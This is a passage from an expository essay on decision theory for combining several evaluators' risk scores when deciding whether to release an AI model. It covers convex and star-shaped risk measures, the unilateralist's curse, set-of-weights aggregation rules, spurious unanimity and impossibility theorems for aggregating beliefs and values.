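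Castagnoli and colleagues consider both extremes too severe, since the first ties up a great deal of money and the second is fragile. Their compromise is

μ × (highest score) + (1 − μ) × (lowest score),

where μ, between 0 and 1, is an index of caution. For A, B and C this is 22.24μ − 8.04, so the decision maker accepts the release if μ is at most about 0.36. The index makes the degree of caution explicit, but B's score has no effect on the result, and the combined measure is generally not convex.

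*Convex Risk Measures for the Aggregation of Multiple Information Sources* (Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos, 2018) proposes a different compromise that does keep convexity. It starts from a central model, the one with the smallest weighted average of squared distances to the evaluators' models. Every other model gets a penalty that depends on how much larger its average is. As the penalties get heavier, the score falls toward the expected loss under the central model.

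The result depends on how we measure distance between models. Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos favor Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one model into another. If we use ordinary straight-line distance between lists of probabilities, the central model is the linear pool, and the penalty depends only on the distance from the pool. Three evaluators who held the pooled probabilities would then produce the same score as A, B and C, so the score wouldn't depend on how much the evaluators disagree.

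### Star-shaped measures

The median and the minimum lose convexity, but they keep the weaker property of being star-shaped. If every evaluator's measure is star-shaped, each evaluator gives a trial with a tenth of the gains and losses at most a tenth of the full release's score. All four rules are monotone and scale with the scores, so the trial's combined score is also at most a tenth of the full release's. An acceptable release therefore stays acceptable at a tenth of the size. Castagnoli and colleagues prove this for averages, highest and lowest scores, and any score chosen by rank, such as the second highest.

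They also prove a kind of converse, that every star-shaped risk measure is the minimum of a collection of convex ones. To see why, take any release that the measure accepts, and consider every release that is at least as good, in every state, as some scaled-down version of it. These releases form a convex set. The measure accepts all of them, because scaling down an acceptable release keeps it acceptable, and so does improving it. If we do this for every acceptable release, the convex sets together make up the whole acceptance set, and each one defines a convex risk measure.

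For the median of three scores, a much smaller collection is enough. For each pair, we imagine a cautious evaluator who reports the higher of the pair's two scores. The evaluator for A and B reports −2.7, and the evaluators for the two pairs that include C report 14.2. The lowest of these is −2.7, which is also the median of the three original scores. A majority vote is therefore the most-lenient-evaluator rule applied to pairs, where a pair accepts only if both members do.

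The theorem is less useful for choosing a rule than it may seem, because all four rules are star-shaped, and any star-shaped rule is formally equivalent to finding one favorable opinion on a large enough imaginary panel. The condition does exclude some rules, because every member of the panel must give withholding a score of zero. Castagnoli and colleagues note that without this requirement, every monotone and translation-invariant measure would be a minimum of convex ones.

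### The unilateralist's curse

The choice between the rules depends partly on how often each one leads to a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the value of the action with some random error. If each has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be beneficial, and the N errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

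1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If five evaluators each independently mistake a harmful release for a safe one 10% of the time, the most-lenient-evaluator rule would approve about 41% of harmful releases (1 − 0.9⁵), even though no individual evaluator is biased. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise without anyone choosing the lenient rule. They observe that when each country decides for itself whether to allow an action that affects them all, the country with the most favorable view is the most likely to allow it.

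Under the strictest-evaluator rule, one mistaken veto can likewise block a beneficial release. If each of five evaluators independently has a 10% chance of rejecting such a release, the rule blocks it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example of a group with this veto problem, since any of its five permanent members can block a resolution.

Requiring a number of acceptances between one and five gives a range of rules between these extremes.

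| Acceptances required, out of five | Wrongly approves | Wrongly blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (most lenient) | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 (median) | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 (strictest) | 0.001% | 41% |

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to approve a harmful release than to block a beneficial one. Suppose that harmful and beneficial releases are equally common. An acceptance is nine times as likely for a beneficial release as for a harmful one, and a rejection is nine times as likely for a harmful one, so an acceptance and a rejection cancel out. A vote of three to two in favor leaves one net acceptance and makes the odds 9 to 1 that the release is beneficial. A vote of four to one leaves three, and makes the odds 9³, or 729, to 1. If wrongly approving a release is 100 times as bad as wrongly blocking one, the decision maker should therefore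 require four acceptances. Giving each evaluator a veto makes sense only if the ratio is above 729. The ratio might be that high for a possible catastrophe, but defending the veto requires an argument that it is, not just a general appeal to caution.

This calculation treats every disagreement as an error about the same fact. It does not apply to evaluators who reject a release because they hold different values or want a wider safety margin, since they may not be wrong about anything.

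The argument for the curse also assumes that evaluators ignore the decision rule. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, which applies earlier work by Feddersen and Pesendorfer on jury voting, argues that rational agents would take the rule into account. Under the lenient rule, an acceptance matters only if everyone else rejects, which would be a strong sign that the release is harmful. In one of the paper's cases, 15 agents whose impressions are 75% accurate should act on a favorable impression only about 15% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar adjustment but doubt that people could make it reliably. Even if they can, *Rational unilateralists* finds that a majority vote reduces mistakes much faster. An evaluator who adjusts also stops reporting its own estimate, which is a drawback if the decision maker wants to know it.

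Correlated errors change these figures a lot. If all five evaluators always make the same mistakes, every rule is wrong 10% of the time and the extra evaluators add nothing. Suppose instead that they share a single verdict half the time and judge independently the other half. The lenient rule then approves a harmful release about 25% of the time, down from 41%. But majority rule does so 5.4% of the time, up from 0.86%, and the strict rule 5% of the time, up from 0.001%.

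Correlation therefore makes the lenient rule less dangerous, but it removes most of the protection that the stricter rules seemed to offer. Bostrom and colleagues argue for majority voting on the condition that individual biases are at least partly independent. Safety evaluators who test the same configurations and read the same documents, all supplied by the developer, may not meet that condition. If all five evaluators accept a release, the odds that it is beneficial are 59,049 to 1 with independent errors, but only about 15 to 1 in the half-shared case.

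## What unanimity requires: a set of weights over the evaluators

The average and the strictest-evaluator rule both preserve convexity and respect unanimity. Unanimity means that if every evaluator ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the combined judgment. Withholding the model is one of the options, so if every evaluator accepts a release, the combined judgment must accept it too. Unanimity also applies to choices between two versions of a release, such as one with strict safeguards and one with looser ones.

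The two rules are the extreme cases of a family that economists have derived from unanimity and a few other conditions. The derivation assumes that the evaluators share values, so they agree on the net loss in every state, but hold different sets of priors. Each evaluator's score is then the highest expected net loss over its set of priors, which is a coherent risk measure.

### The worst weighted average

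Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, start with experts who, like A, B and C, each have a single probability model. If the decision maker also has a single model, unanimity holds for every pair of options and every utility function exactly when that model is a linear pool. But a linear pool needs exact weights, and someone who is unsure whom to trust may see no reason to give an expert 0.3 rather than 0.4. Crès and colleagues therefore let the decision maker keep a whole set of weights, Λ, and judge each option by the least favorable weights in the set. With losses counted as positive, the rule is

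ρ(X) = max over λ in Λ of { λ₁ρ₁(X) + … + λₙρₙ(X) }.

Each λ is a list of weights, one per evaluator, that are zero or more and add up to 1.

Suppose the weights on A, B and C can each be anything from 0.2 to 0.5. The least favorable choice gives C as much as possible, then B, and leaves A with the minimum:

0.5 × 14.2 + 0.3 × (−2.7) + 0.2 × (−8.04) ≈ 4.68.

The decision maker rejects the release. Applying the same weights to the probabilities gives a model with a 1.17% chance of catastrophe, and the expected net loss under that model is also 4.68.

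The 0.5 weight goes to whichever evaluator is most worried about the release, which is C here but would be A for a release that worried A most. The decision maker can therefore decide how much a dissenter counts before anyone knows who the dissenter will be. The size of the set determines how close the rule comes to a veto, as the last column of the table shows.

| Weights allowed | Least favorable weights (A, B, C) | Score | Highest score from C at which the release still passes |
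| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights only | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.15 | 10.74 |
| Each from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 4.68 | 4.84 |
| Any weights | 0, 0, 1 | 14.2 | 0 |

The first row is the average and the last is the strictest-evaluator rule. The decision maker rejects this release under any set that includes equal weights, because the average alone is enough to reject it. With A's and B's weights still allowed to go up to 0.5, the decision maker would accept only if C's weight were capped at about 0.24 or less.

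Crès and colleagues explain why they would not allow every weighting. Suppose nine experts put the probability of an event at 0.4 and one puts it at 0.1. If any weights are possible, the decision maker has to consider every probability from 0.1 to 0.4. The range would be the same if nine experts had said 0.1 and only one had said 0.4, so the number of experts on each side makes no difference. If each of the ten weights must be between 0.05 and 0.2, the range becomes 0.34 to 0.385 in the first case and 0.115 to 0.16 in the second.

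The weights can also be read as probabilities. If one evaluator has the right assessment and the decision maker doesn't know which, each λ gives every evaluator a probability of being right, and Λ is a set of these priors. Crès and colleagues find this a useful metaphor but stress that nothing in their model represents the truth. A larger Λ may mean that the decision maker knows less about the evaluators or simply dislikes uncertainty more.

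### Why final scores are enough

To use this rule, a decision maker needs only the evaluators' final scores, not their full sets of priors. Proposition 1 in the same paper shows that averaging the evaluators' scores gives the same result as averaging their models, provided the decision maker uses the same set of weights and takes the worst case both times.

Take the two-state release, with an expected net loss of −10 + 1,010q when q is the probability of catastrophe. One evaluator considers every q from 0.002 to 0.006, and a second considers every q from 0.01 to 0.02. Their scores are −3.94 and 10.2. If the second evaluator's weight can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, the worst weighted average of the scores is

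0.4 × (−3.94) + 0.6 × 10.2 ≈ 4.54.

The longer method first combines the models. The lowest combined probability of catastrophe is 0.7 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0044, and the highest is 0.4 × 0.006 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.0144. At 0.0144 the expected net loss is again 4.54.

The proof uses the fact that, as with the linear pool, averaging the models with given weights also averages their expected net losses. That average is highest when each evaluator contributes its own worst model, whose expected net loss is that evaluator's score. Taking the worst weights afterward therefore gives the same maximum whether we combine the models or the scores.

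This is convenient when evaluators cannot share their reasoning, perhaps because it is classified or contains a developer's secrets. Each can report a single number, and the decision maker loses nothing as long as the set-of-weights rule is the right one.

### A cautious panel and a confident decision maker

Unanimity is enough to produce the linear pool with single probabilities, but not with sets of priors. With sets, it implies only that the combined score depends on the evaluators' scores and never falls when one of them rises.

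Crès and colleagues give an example with two states and two experts. The first expert thinks state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and the second thinks the reverse. Both are cautious, so each judges an option by the worst probabilities they consider possible. The decision maker adopts the only probabilities that both experts consider possible, one half for each state.

Consider a release with a net loss of −12 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. The first expert's worst case is an even chance of each state, which gives a score of −1. The second expert's worst case is that state 2 is certain, which gives 10. The decision maker's score is −1. If we swap the two losses, the experts swap scores and the decision maker's score is still −1. For every release, the decision maker's score equals the more favorable of the two experts' scores.

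This is the most-lenient-evaluator rule, and it satisfies unanimity. It usually violates convexity, but not with these experts, because the result is an ordinary expected loss. Crès and colleagues call the result "an optimistic mix of the pessimistic views of the experts" and object that it leaves the decision maker with a confident even-odds belief that neither expert holds.

To exclude such cases, they add an axiom called expert uncertainty aversion. If every evaluator scores a release X no higher than a certain weighted average of its scores for some other releases, the decision maker's score for X must be no higher than the same weighted average of the decision maker's own scores. In the example, each evaluator gives the two releases an average score of 4.5, and a sure loss of 4.5 also scores 4.5. The decision maker's average for the two releases is −1, so the sure loss scores higher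 than that average, which violates the axiom.

The axiom does not require the reverse. Suppose one evaluator is certain of state 1 and another is certain of state 2. One release has a loss of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and a second release has the opposite losses. Each evaluator's scores for the two releases average 0.5. A decision maker who doesn't know whom to believe may reasonably score both releases at 1, since either could fail.

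Crès and colleagues prove that expert uncertainty aversion, which includes unanimity as a special case, holds exactly when the decision maker's scores follow the set-of-weights rule. The set need not be unique. For instance, if all the evaluators hold the same priors, every set of weights gives the same scores.

### From one panel to every panel

The extra axiom is unnecessary if we require one rule that works for every possible panel of evaluators, whatever their sets of priors. Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, considers such rules and requires them to satisfy unanimity and weak independence. Weak independence means that if the evaluators' scores for a release stay the same while their other opinions change, the combined score for that release also stays the same.

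Hill's first theorem is that a rule meets both conditions exactly when it is a set-of-weights rule that uses the same set of weights for every panel. This time the set is unique. The theorem assumes that there are at least three states and that the evaluators and the decision maker share one utility function. It also assumes that the decision maker follows maxmin expected utility, so that the combined score is always a coherent risk measure.

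#### How the proof works

Hill first shows that the combined score depends only on the list of individual scores. Weak independence nearly guarantees this, but it still allows the rule to give two releases different combined scores when their lists are the same. To rule this out, he looks for a panel whose members give both releases exactly those scores. Applying unanimity in both directions then shows that the two combined scores are equal. Where no such panel exists, he connects the two releases through intermediate ones.

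Next, we show that the rule is convex in the lists of scores. Suppose two lists, a and b, satisfy aᵢ + bᵢ ≤ 1 for every evaluator i. Divide the states into three events, and let evaluator i give them probabilities aᵢ, bᵢ and 1 − aᵢ − bᵢ. A release that loses 1 only in the first event gets the list a, a release that loses 1 only in the second gets b, and an equal mixture of the two gets the average of the lists. The decision maker's measure is convex for this panel, so the mixture's combined score is at most the average of the two releases' combined scores. Shifting and rescaling extend the result to all other lists.

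The rule is also monotone, and it shifts and scales with the scores. It is therefore a coherent risk measure, with evaluators in place of states. Such a measure can be written in its dual representation as the maximum expected score over a set of probability models, and here each model is a list of weights on the evaluators.

The construction also shows why three states are needed. With only two, aᵢ and bᵢ would always have to add up to 1. Hill gives an example of a rule that is allowed in that case, the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores, which is the compromise of Castagnoli and colleagues with μ at one half. This midpoint is always a coherent measure with two states, but it may not be with three or more. An analysis that distinguishes only "catastrophe" from "no catastrophe" therefore allows more rules than one with the three states of the example.

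#### What does the work

The median and the lowest score both respect unanimity and depend only on the individual scores. Hill's theorem excludes them because, for some panels, they do not produce a coherent measure. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends heavily on convexity. A decision maker who sees no reason to require convexity, perhaps because a release cannot be partial, can use the median without overruling a unanimous panel.

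A decision maker who agrees to use only final scores and wants a coherent measure must also accept unanimity. Hill also proves that the two conditions together are equivalent to a single one, under which the same list of scores always leads to the same combined score, whichever release it belongs to.

#### Weights with a cost

Hill's second theorem covers variational preferences, in which evaluators attach penalties to their models. The evaluators and the decision maker all have such preferences and share a utility function with no upper limit, no lower limit or neither. Unanimity and weak independence then lead to

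ρ(X) = max over λ of { λ₁ρ₁(X) + … + λₙρₙ(X) − e(λ) },

where e(λ) is a convex cost for using the weights λ, and the lowest cost is zero. The set-of-weights rule is the case in which every cost is zero or infinite.

Suppose the decision maker's preferred weights for A, B and C are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which carry no penalty. Moving all the way to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 carries a penalty of 6, moving partway carries a proportionally smaller one, and other weights are ruled out. The preferred weights give −1.46, and the alternative gives 4.68 − 6 = −1.32. The risk is the larger figure, −1.32, so the decision maker accepts. If every gain and loss doubles but the penalty stays at 6, the figures become −2.91 and 9.36 − 6 = 3.36, and the decision maker rejects. With a penalty, the decision maker gives the more worried evaluators extra weight only when enough is at stake.

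### The same form from risk measures

Righi derives this formula without using preferences or unanimity. His Theorem 4.11 starts from any collection of convex risk measures and a function that combines their scores. If the function is monotone, translation-invariant, convex and suitably continuous, the combined score is the highest value, over all lists of weights, of the weighted average of the scores minus a penalty for those weights. The penalty is the most by which the weighted average can exceed the combined score for any list of scores.

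The theorem also gives the combined penalty for each probability model Q:

α(Q) = min over λ of { α_λ(Q) + e(λ) }.

Here α_λ(Q) is the penalty that Q would have if the decision maker averaged the scores with weights λ. Hill's second theorem uses the same penalty in different notation. If the combining function also scales with the scores, the penalty on each list of weights is either zero or infinite, which leaves a set of weights. Righi identifies this set as a single list of weights for the average and as all lists of weights for the strictest rule.

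Righi assumes that the combining function is convex, while Hill derives this from the requirement that the result be convex for every panel. Righi's version needs no minimum number of states, and it may be easier to apply to a real panel, whose members might use Expected Shortfall, an entropic measure and plain expected loss. But it gives no reason to want a convex combining function, so a decision maker still needs Hill's argument or the expert uncertainty aversion of Crès and colleagues to justify one.

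### When agreement misleads

All these results assume that the evaluators' final scores are enough to make the decision. But evaluators can agree on a score for incompatible reasons, and then it is less clear that the decision maker should adopt that score.

*Confidence, consensus and aggregation* (Hill, 2025) illustrates this with two experts, Laura and Ray, who are asked about a rise in interest rates. Laura gives a probability of 0.9 that it will have a limited effect on the labor market and 0.1 that it will have a limited effect on real estate. Ray's probabilities are reversed. Both give a probability of 0.09 that the effect will be limited in both markets, so every linear pool of their views also gives 0.09, whatever the weights.

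If Laura specializes in labor markets and Ray in real estate, the decision maker might prefer to believe each about their own field. Both probabilities would then be 0.9, and the probability of a limited effect in both markets would have to be at least 0.8. Economists call an agreement like the one on 0.09 spurious unanimity. The same thing could happen with a model that is dangerous only if it can both design a pathogen and evade DNA order screening. A specialist in each step might be confident that the model can do that step but doubt that it can do the other, so both specialists would report a low risk.

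Hill's alternative takes into account how confident each expert is in each judgment. The combined model is the one that departs least, in total, from the experts' opinions, with departures from more confident opinions counting for more. Linear pooling is the special case in which each expert's confidence is the same on every issue and departures are measured by squared distance. When confidence varies by issue, the combined model moves toward Laura's opinion on labor and Ray's on real estate. This method requires the decision maker to collect much more than a score from each evaluator, and someone has to judge whether the evaluators' stated confidence is deserved.

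Separate evidence creates a similar problem. In the two-state release, suppose two evaluators start with a one-in-1,000 probability of catastrophe. Each then finds a different, independent warning sign that is nine times as likely if the release would end in catastrophe. Each evaluator raises the probability to about 0.0089 and calculates an expected net loss of −0.98, so both accept. Any set of weights over the two evaluators also gives −0.98. But someone who had seen both signs would put the probability at 0.075 and the expected net loss at 65.75.

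People can easily miss that two weak signs of a rare event may together be strong evidence for it. Piccione and Rubinstein study this failure in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* and show that common ways of combining opinions can give very different results from Bayesian updating. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* similarly objects to rules that keep the combined forecast between the lowest and highest individual ones, because forecasters often know different things. For example, one analyst may follow the local news in Russia and another in the United States. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, use the term "complementary ignorance" for agreement that exists only because people have different private information.

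If the two evaluators had found the same warning sign, −0.98 would be the right answer. Their scores are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only final scores can be right in both. This is a serious objection to weak independence, though less so when the evaluators have exchanged their evidence before scoring. Proposition 1 shows that the scores contain everything the set-of-weights rule uses, but the decision maker may need to know more, so the proposition gives no reason to skip that exchange.

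### Other rules that start from the scores

#### Conflict and imprecision

In *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009) distinguish experts who disagree from experts who are unsure. They imagine a company that, before investing in a ski resort, asks two climate experts how often winters will be snowy. In one situation, the first expert says a quarter of winters and the second says three quarters. In another, both say the figure could be anywhere between a quarter and three quarters. A decision maker who combines the reports into a range gets the same range both times. Yet in an experiment by Laure Cabantous, professional actuaries preferred the agreed but imprecise estimate to the conflicting precise ones.

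Their rule first shrinks each expert's set of priors toward its center and then applies a set of weights that treats the two experts alike. With two states, θ measures aversion to imprecision and α measures aversion to conflict, both between 0 and 1. For the ski resort, the company acts as if the frequency of snowy winters were 1/2 − θ/4 when the experts agree on the range and 1/2 − α/4 when they conflict. It prefers the agreed range if α is greater than θ.

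The rule of Crès and colleagues does not shrink the experts' sets, which is equivalent to setting θ at 1. It can never treat conflict as worse than an agreed range with the same endpoints. That may be acceptable for a release decision, since it isn't obvious that a catastrophe should worry us less when two evaluators give the same vague range than when they conflict. In the published version (2013), Gajdos and Vergnaud stress that procedures that combine the information before deciding cannot reproduce the actuaries' preference.

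#### Smooth averages

Nascimento (2012), in *The ex-ante aggregation of opinions under uncertainty*, lets experts have almost any attitude to uncertain probabilities. His rule is a compromise between the utilitarian criterion, which takes the average, and the Rawlsian criterion, which takes the worst case. Hill notes that it resembles his own rule with a penalty on weights. Nascimento derives his rule for a single panel rather than for every possible panel, but he needs preferences over lotteries whose prizes are uncertain options.

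The set-of-weights rule has a hard boundary, so it may allow a weight of 0.5 and exclude 0.51. In *Smooth aggregation of Bayesian experts*, Stanca (2021) derives a more gradual rule. He keeps unanimity and gives each expert a single probability model, but doesn't require the combined preference to follow expected utility. The combined judgment is then a sum with one term for each expert. If the decision maker also dislikes uncertainty about probabilities, the rule resembles the smooth ambiguity criterion, which gives high losses more than proportional weight.

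One rule of this type is

(1/κ) log(w₁e^(κρ₁) + … + wₙe^(κρₙ)),

where the w's are ordinary weights and κ sets the degree of caution. With equal weights and κ = 0.1, A, B and C get a combined score of 5.78. This is the entropic measure again, with evaluators in place of states. It also fits Hill's second formula, with the relative entropy of λ with respect to w, divided by κ, as the cost. Most other smooth rules are not translation-invariant, so an extra benefit of 1 in every state need not lower the combined score by exactly 1.

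#### Weights for groups

*Aggregation of opinions and risk measures* (Amarante and Ghossoub, 2021) describes a much larger class of "non-linear pools". These are averages based on a capacity, which assigns every group of evaluators a weight that need not equal the sum of its members' weights.

To use a capacity, we can add evaluators to a group one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and give each one the amount by which it raises the group's weight. Suppose any single evaluator has weight 0.5, any pair 0.8 and all three 1. In the example, C gets 0.5, B 0.3 and A 0.2, so the score is 4.68, as before. If instead any single evaluator has weight 0 and any pair has weight 1, B gets all the weight and the score is −2.7, the median.

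The class includes linear pools, the rule of Crès and colleagues, and quantiles such as the median. It also covers experts who differ widely in their attitudes to uncertainty. Many of its rules respect unanimity but violate convexity, so the class is more useful for surveying the options than for choosing among them. In the example, moving from the first capacity to the second removes a lone evaluator's influence and reverses the decision.

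#### Doubting the whole panel

Every rule in the set-of-weights family assumes that the truth lies somewhere among the evaluators' models. *Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (Athanassoglou, Bosetti and de Maere d'Aertrycke, 2012) studies research funding when experts disagree about how effective a technology will be, and adds uncertainty about how to combine their estimates. A decision maker might also suspect that all the estimates are wrong.

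Hill describes a criterion for this case that considers every probability model and penalizes each by its relative entropy from the nearest expert's model. In terms of losses, the result is the highest of the experts' entropic scores, which is C's 28.3 when γ = 0.001.

If C left the panel, the combined score would drop to B's 0.97 and the decision maker would still reject the release, although A and B both accept it on expected net loss. This violates unanimity. Rejecting the release is defensible if A and B could have made the same mistake, for example by relying on the same flawed test, but it also means that evaluators who judge by expected loss can't be sure the decision maker will approve a release they all accept.

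Dong-Xuan (2024) also addresses this doubt in *Aggregation of misspecified experts*, as does Mudekereza (2025) in *Robust Social Planning*, which studies how a planner should select a model when people's values differ and their beliefs may be distorted.

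## When evaluators differ on values as well as probabilities

The set-of-weights rule assumes that all evaluators assign the same net loss to each outcome. If they don't, they may all accept a release that is bad once someone adds up their losses.

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each have a regulator who counts only the effects on their own country. Releasing a certain model would help one country a little and hurt the other a lot. Country A gains in state s, and country B gains otherwise. Each regulator is confident that their own country will gain.

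| | Net loss in s | Net loss otherwise | Probability of s | Expected net loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator 1 | −1 | 5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Regulator 2 | 5 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | | |

Both regulators accept, yet their losses add up to 4 in either state, so the probability the decision maker gives to s makes no difference. Weighting the regulators unequally doesn't help either, unless one gets more than five-sixths of the total weight.

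The payoffs come from a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004). Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5. Both want to fight only because each thinks he is very likely to win. In Hill's example of spurious unanimity, Laura and Ray disagreed only about probabilities, but the duelists and the regulators also disagree about values, and the two disagreements cancel out.

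### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) prove, in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, that a group meeting four conditions must take its probabilities from a single member. The group maximizes expected utility; its probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on their values; it adopts the members' probabilities when they all agree; and it never picks an option if every member prefers another. These conditions rule out the linear pool and any other rule that uses more than one evaluator's probabilities.

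A 1995 theorem by Philippe Mongin does not assume that the group combines probabilities and values separately. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) explains it informally. The theorem assumes that the evaluators and the decision maker all satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, so each maximizes expected utility with one probability model. It also assumes that the evaluators have different probabilities and, roughly, rank some outcomes in opposite ways. If the decision maker must follow the evaluators only when they all strictly prefer the same option, the decision maker has to copy one evaluator's probabilities or one evaluator's values. If the requirement also covers cases where some evaluators are indifferent, no rule meets all these conditions.

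The conflict is clearest when each regulator cares about something the other doesn't. Suppose two versions of a release differ only in their effects on the first country. One causes an extra loss of 1 there if s occurs, and the other an extra loss of 0.9 for certain. Regulator 1 is indifferent between them, and so is Regulator 2, whose country neither version affects. The decision maker must therefore be indifferent too. If Regulator 1's losses count at all, the decision maker must then give s a probability of 0.9. The same argument for the second country gives 0.1. The decision maker can't hold both probabilities, so one regulator's losses must get no weight.

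Agreeing on probabilities would solve this problem for evaluators who go by expected loss, but not for more cautious ones. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) assumes that everyone, including the decision maker, has a complete and consistent ranking, and that there are some options, such as sure outcomes, on which none of them is averse to uncertainty. It also assumes that each evaluator cares about some difference that leaves the others indifferent. If the decision maker respects unanimous strict preferences, the combined score is a weighted sum of the individual scores, at least for options with two possible outcomes. But an evaluator who is averse to uncertainty must then get either all the weight or none, even if all the evaluators have the same set of priors.

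One of their examples, restated in losses, shows why. A release results in a loss of 1 for Regulator 1 only in one state, and a loss of 1 for Regulator 2 only in the other. Both regulators consider every probability possible, so each scores the release by its worst case, which is 1. With equal weights, the combined score is also 1, but the weighted loss is only 0.5 whichever state occurs. The combined score includes two worst cases that cannot happen together, so the release looks worse than a sure weighted loss of 0.6.

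This violates monotonicity for the combined loss. In *On the impossibility of preference aggregation under uncertainty*, Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2005) report that dropping a weak form of monotonicity for the decision maker makes aggregation possible. That seems a lot to give up, since monotonicity is the least controversial of the axioms. Evaluators with shared values avoid the problem because none of them cares about a difference that leaves the others indifferent.

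### The case against unanimity

Many economists respond to these theorems by giving up unanimity rather than the decision maker's rationality. Mongin argues for this more directly. A decision maker needs a reason to choose one option over another, and people's preference for it is not enough. The reasons behind that preference could be enough, but they conflict when unanimity is spurious. The decision maker is then obliged neither to accept the release nor to reject it. In the regulators' case, rejecting it also requires adding losses across countries.

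Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbor. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. Others value that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience and change nothing important. Similarly, one evaluator could support an AI model because they hope it will replace a profession, and another because they are sure it won't.

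Smaller differences in values can also mislead a decision maker. Suppose A and C keep their probabilities from the three-state example but disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. A thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely and puts the net loss at 8,000, while C thinks it is 20 times as likely and puts the loss at 250. The table gives the expected net loss for each combination of their views.

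| | A's probabilities | C's probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's losses | −1.04 | 154.2 |
| C's losses | −8.79 | −0.8 |

Each evaluator accepts the release, and their scores average −0.92. But if the decision maker averages their probabilities and their losses separately, the catastrophe has a probability of 1.05% and a net loss of 4,125, and the expected net loss is about 35.9, which means rejecting the release. Averaging scores and averaging probabilities gave the same answer when the evaluators shared values, but the two methods now lead to opposite decisions because averaging separately combines C's probabilities with A's losses, which neither evaluator's score does.

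Gilboa and colleagues cite a similar example from Howard Raiffa, who thought the separate averages were the right guide. But a decision maker who trusts A about probabilities and C about harm would instead use −8.79 and accept.

Evaluators might even agree spuriously on the combining rule. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two groups of voters with opposite aims who both support a two-thirds rule because each group believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. If evaluators support a rule because each expects to win under it, their agreement gives the decision maker little reason to think the rule is good.

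### Weaker unanimity conditions

Gilboa and colleagues apply the unanimity requirement only to choices where all the evaluators agree on the probability of each outcome. If every evaluator is indifferent between two such options, the decision maker must be too. They prove that, if everyone maximizes expected utility, this condition holds exactly when the decision maker's probabilities and values are each a linear combination of the evaluators'. The two combinations can use different weights, and ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. The two regulators disagree about s, so the decision maker no longer has to follow their agreement.

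Pivato and Tchouante apply unanimity only to options that depend on events whose probabilities everyone almost agrees on. The combined values are again a weighted sum, but the condition does not constrain the combined beliefs. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also combines values linearly but argues for pooling probabilities geometrically if the group has to update rationally.

Even agreement on both probabilities and values can mislead, as with the two evaluators who found separate warning signs. Mongin gives an example in which people can correct such a mistake without sharing their evidence. Suppose a tenth of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then says whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball expects the other person to have drawn a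 black one, and so says "odd." If both say "odd," each can work out from the other's answer that both drew white balls and the total is two, which is even. More complicated cases may need several rounds of exchange.

### Evaluators with several priors

In *Robust Social Decisions* (2016), Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon allow evaluators to leave some options unranked. An evaluator prefers one option to another only if the first does at least as well under every model in the evaluator's set of priors. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) restates the main results. If we again assume that each evaluator cares about some difference that leaves the others indifferent, unanimity holds exactly when the combined losses are a weighted sum and every model the decision maker uses belongs to the set of each evaluator with positive weight. The evaluators'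 sets can differ as long as they share at least one model.

If Regulator 1 puts the probability of s between 0.4 and 0.9, and Regulator 2 puts it between 0.1 and 0.6, the decision maker can use any probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. Neither regulator now accepts the release under all its models. A shared model prevents the earlier problem because if both regulators expected a gain under it, their total expected loss would be negative. But if their ranges were 0.85 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.15, both would accept, and the decision maker could satisfy unanimity only by ignoring one regulator.

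For panels with no shared model, Danan and colleagues apply unanimity only to options whose outcomes all the evaluators rank the same way. The decision maker can then use any set of mixtures of the evaluators' models as priors, which in the last example allows any probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. The restricted condition can always be satisfied, but it gives less guidance.

Alon and Gayer (2016), whose result Mudekereza summarizes, reach a similar rule when each evaluator has a single model and the decision maker follows maxmin expected utility. The decision maker adds up the evaluators' values and considers a set of weighted averages of their probabilities. If A's and C's losses get equal weight, and each evaluator's probabilities can get a weight from 0.3 to 0.7, the release scores about 52.2.

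#### Penalties and fear of error

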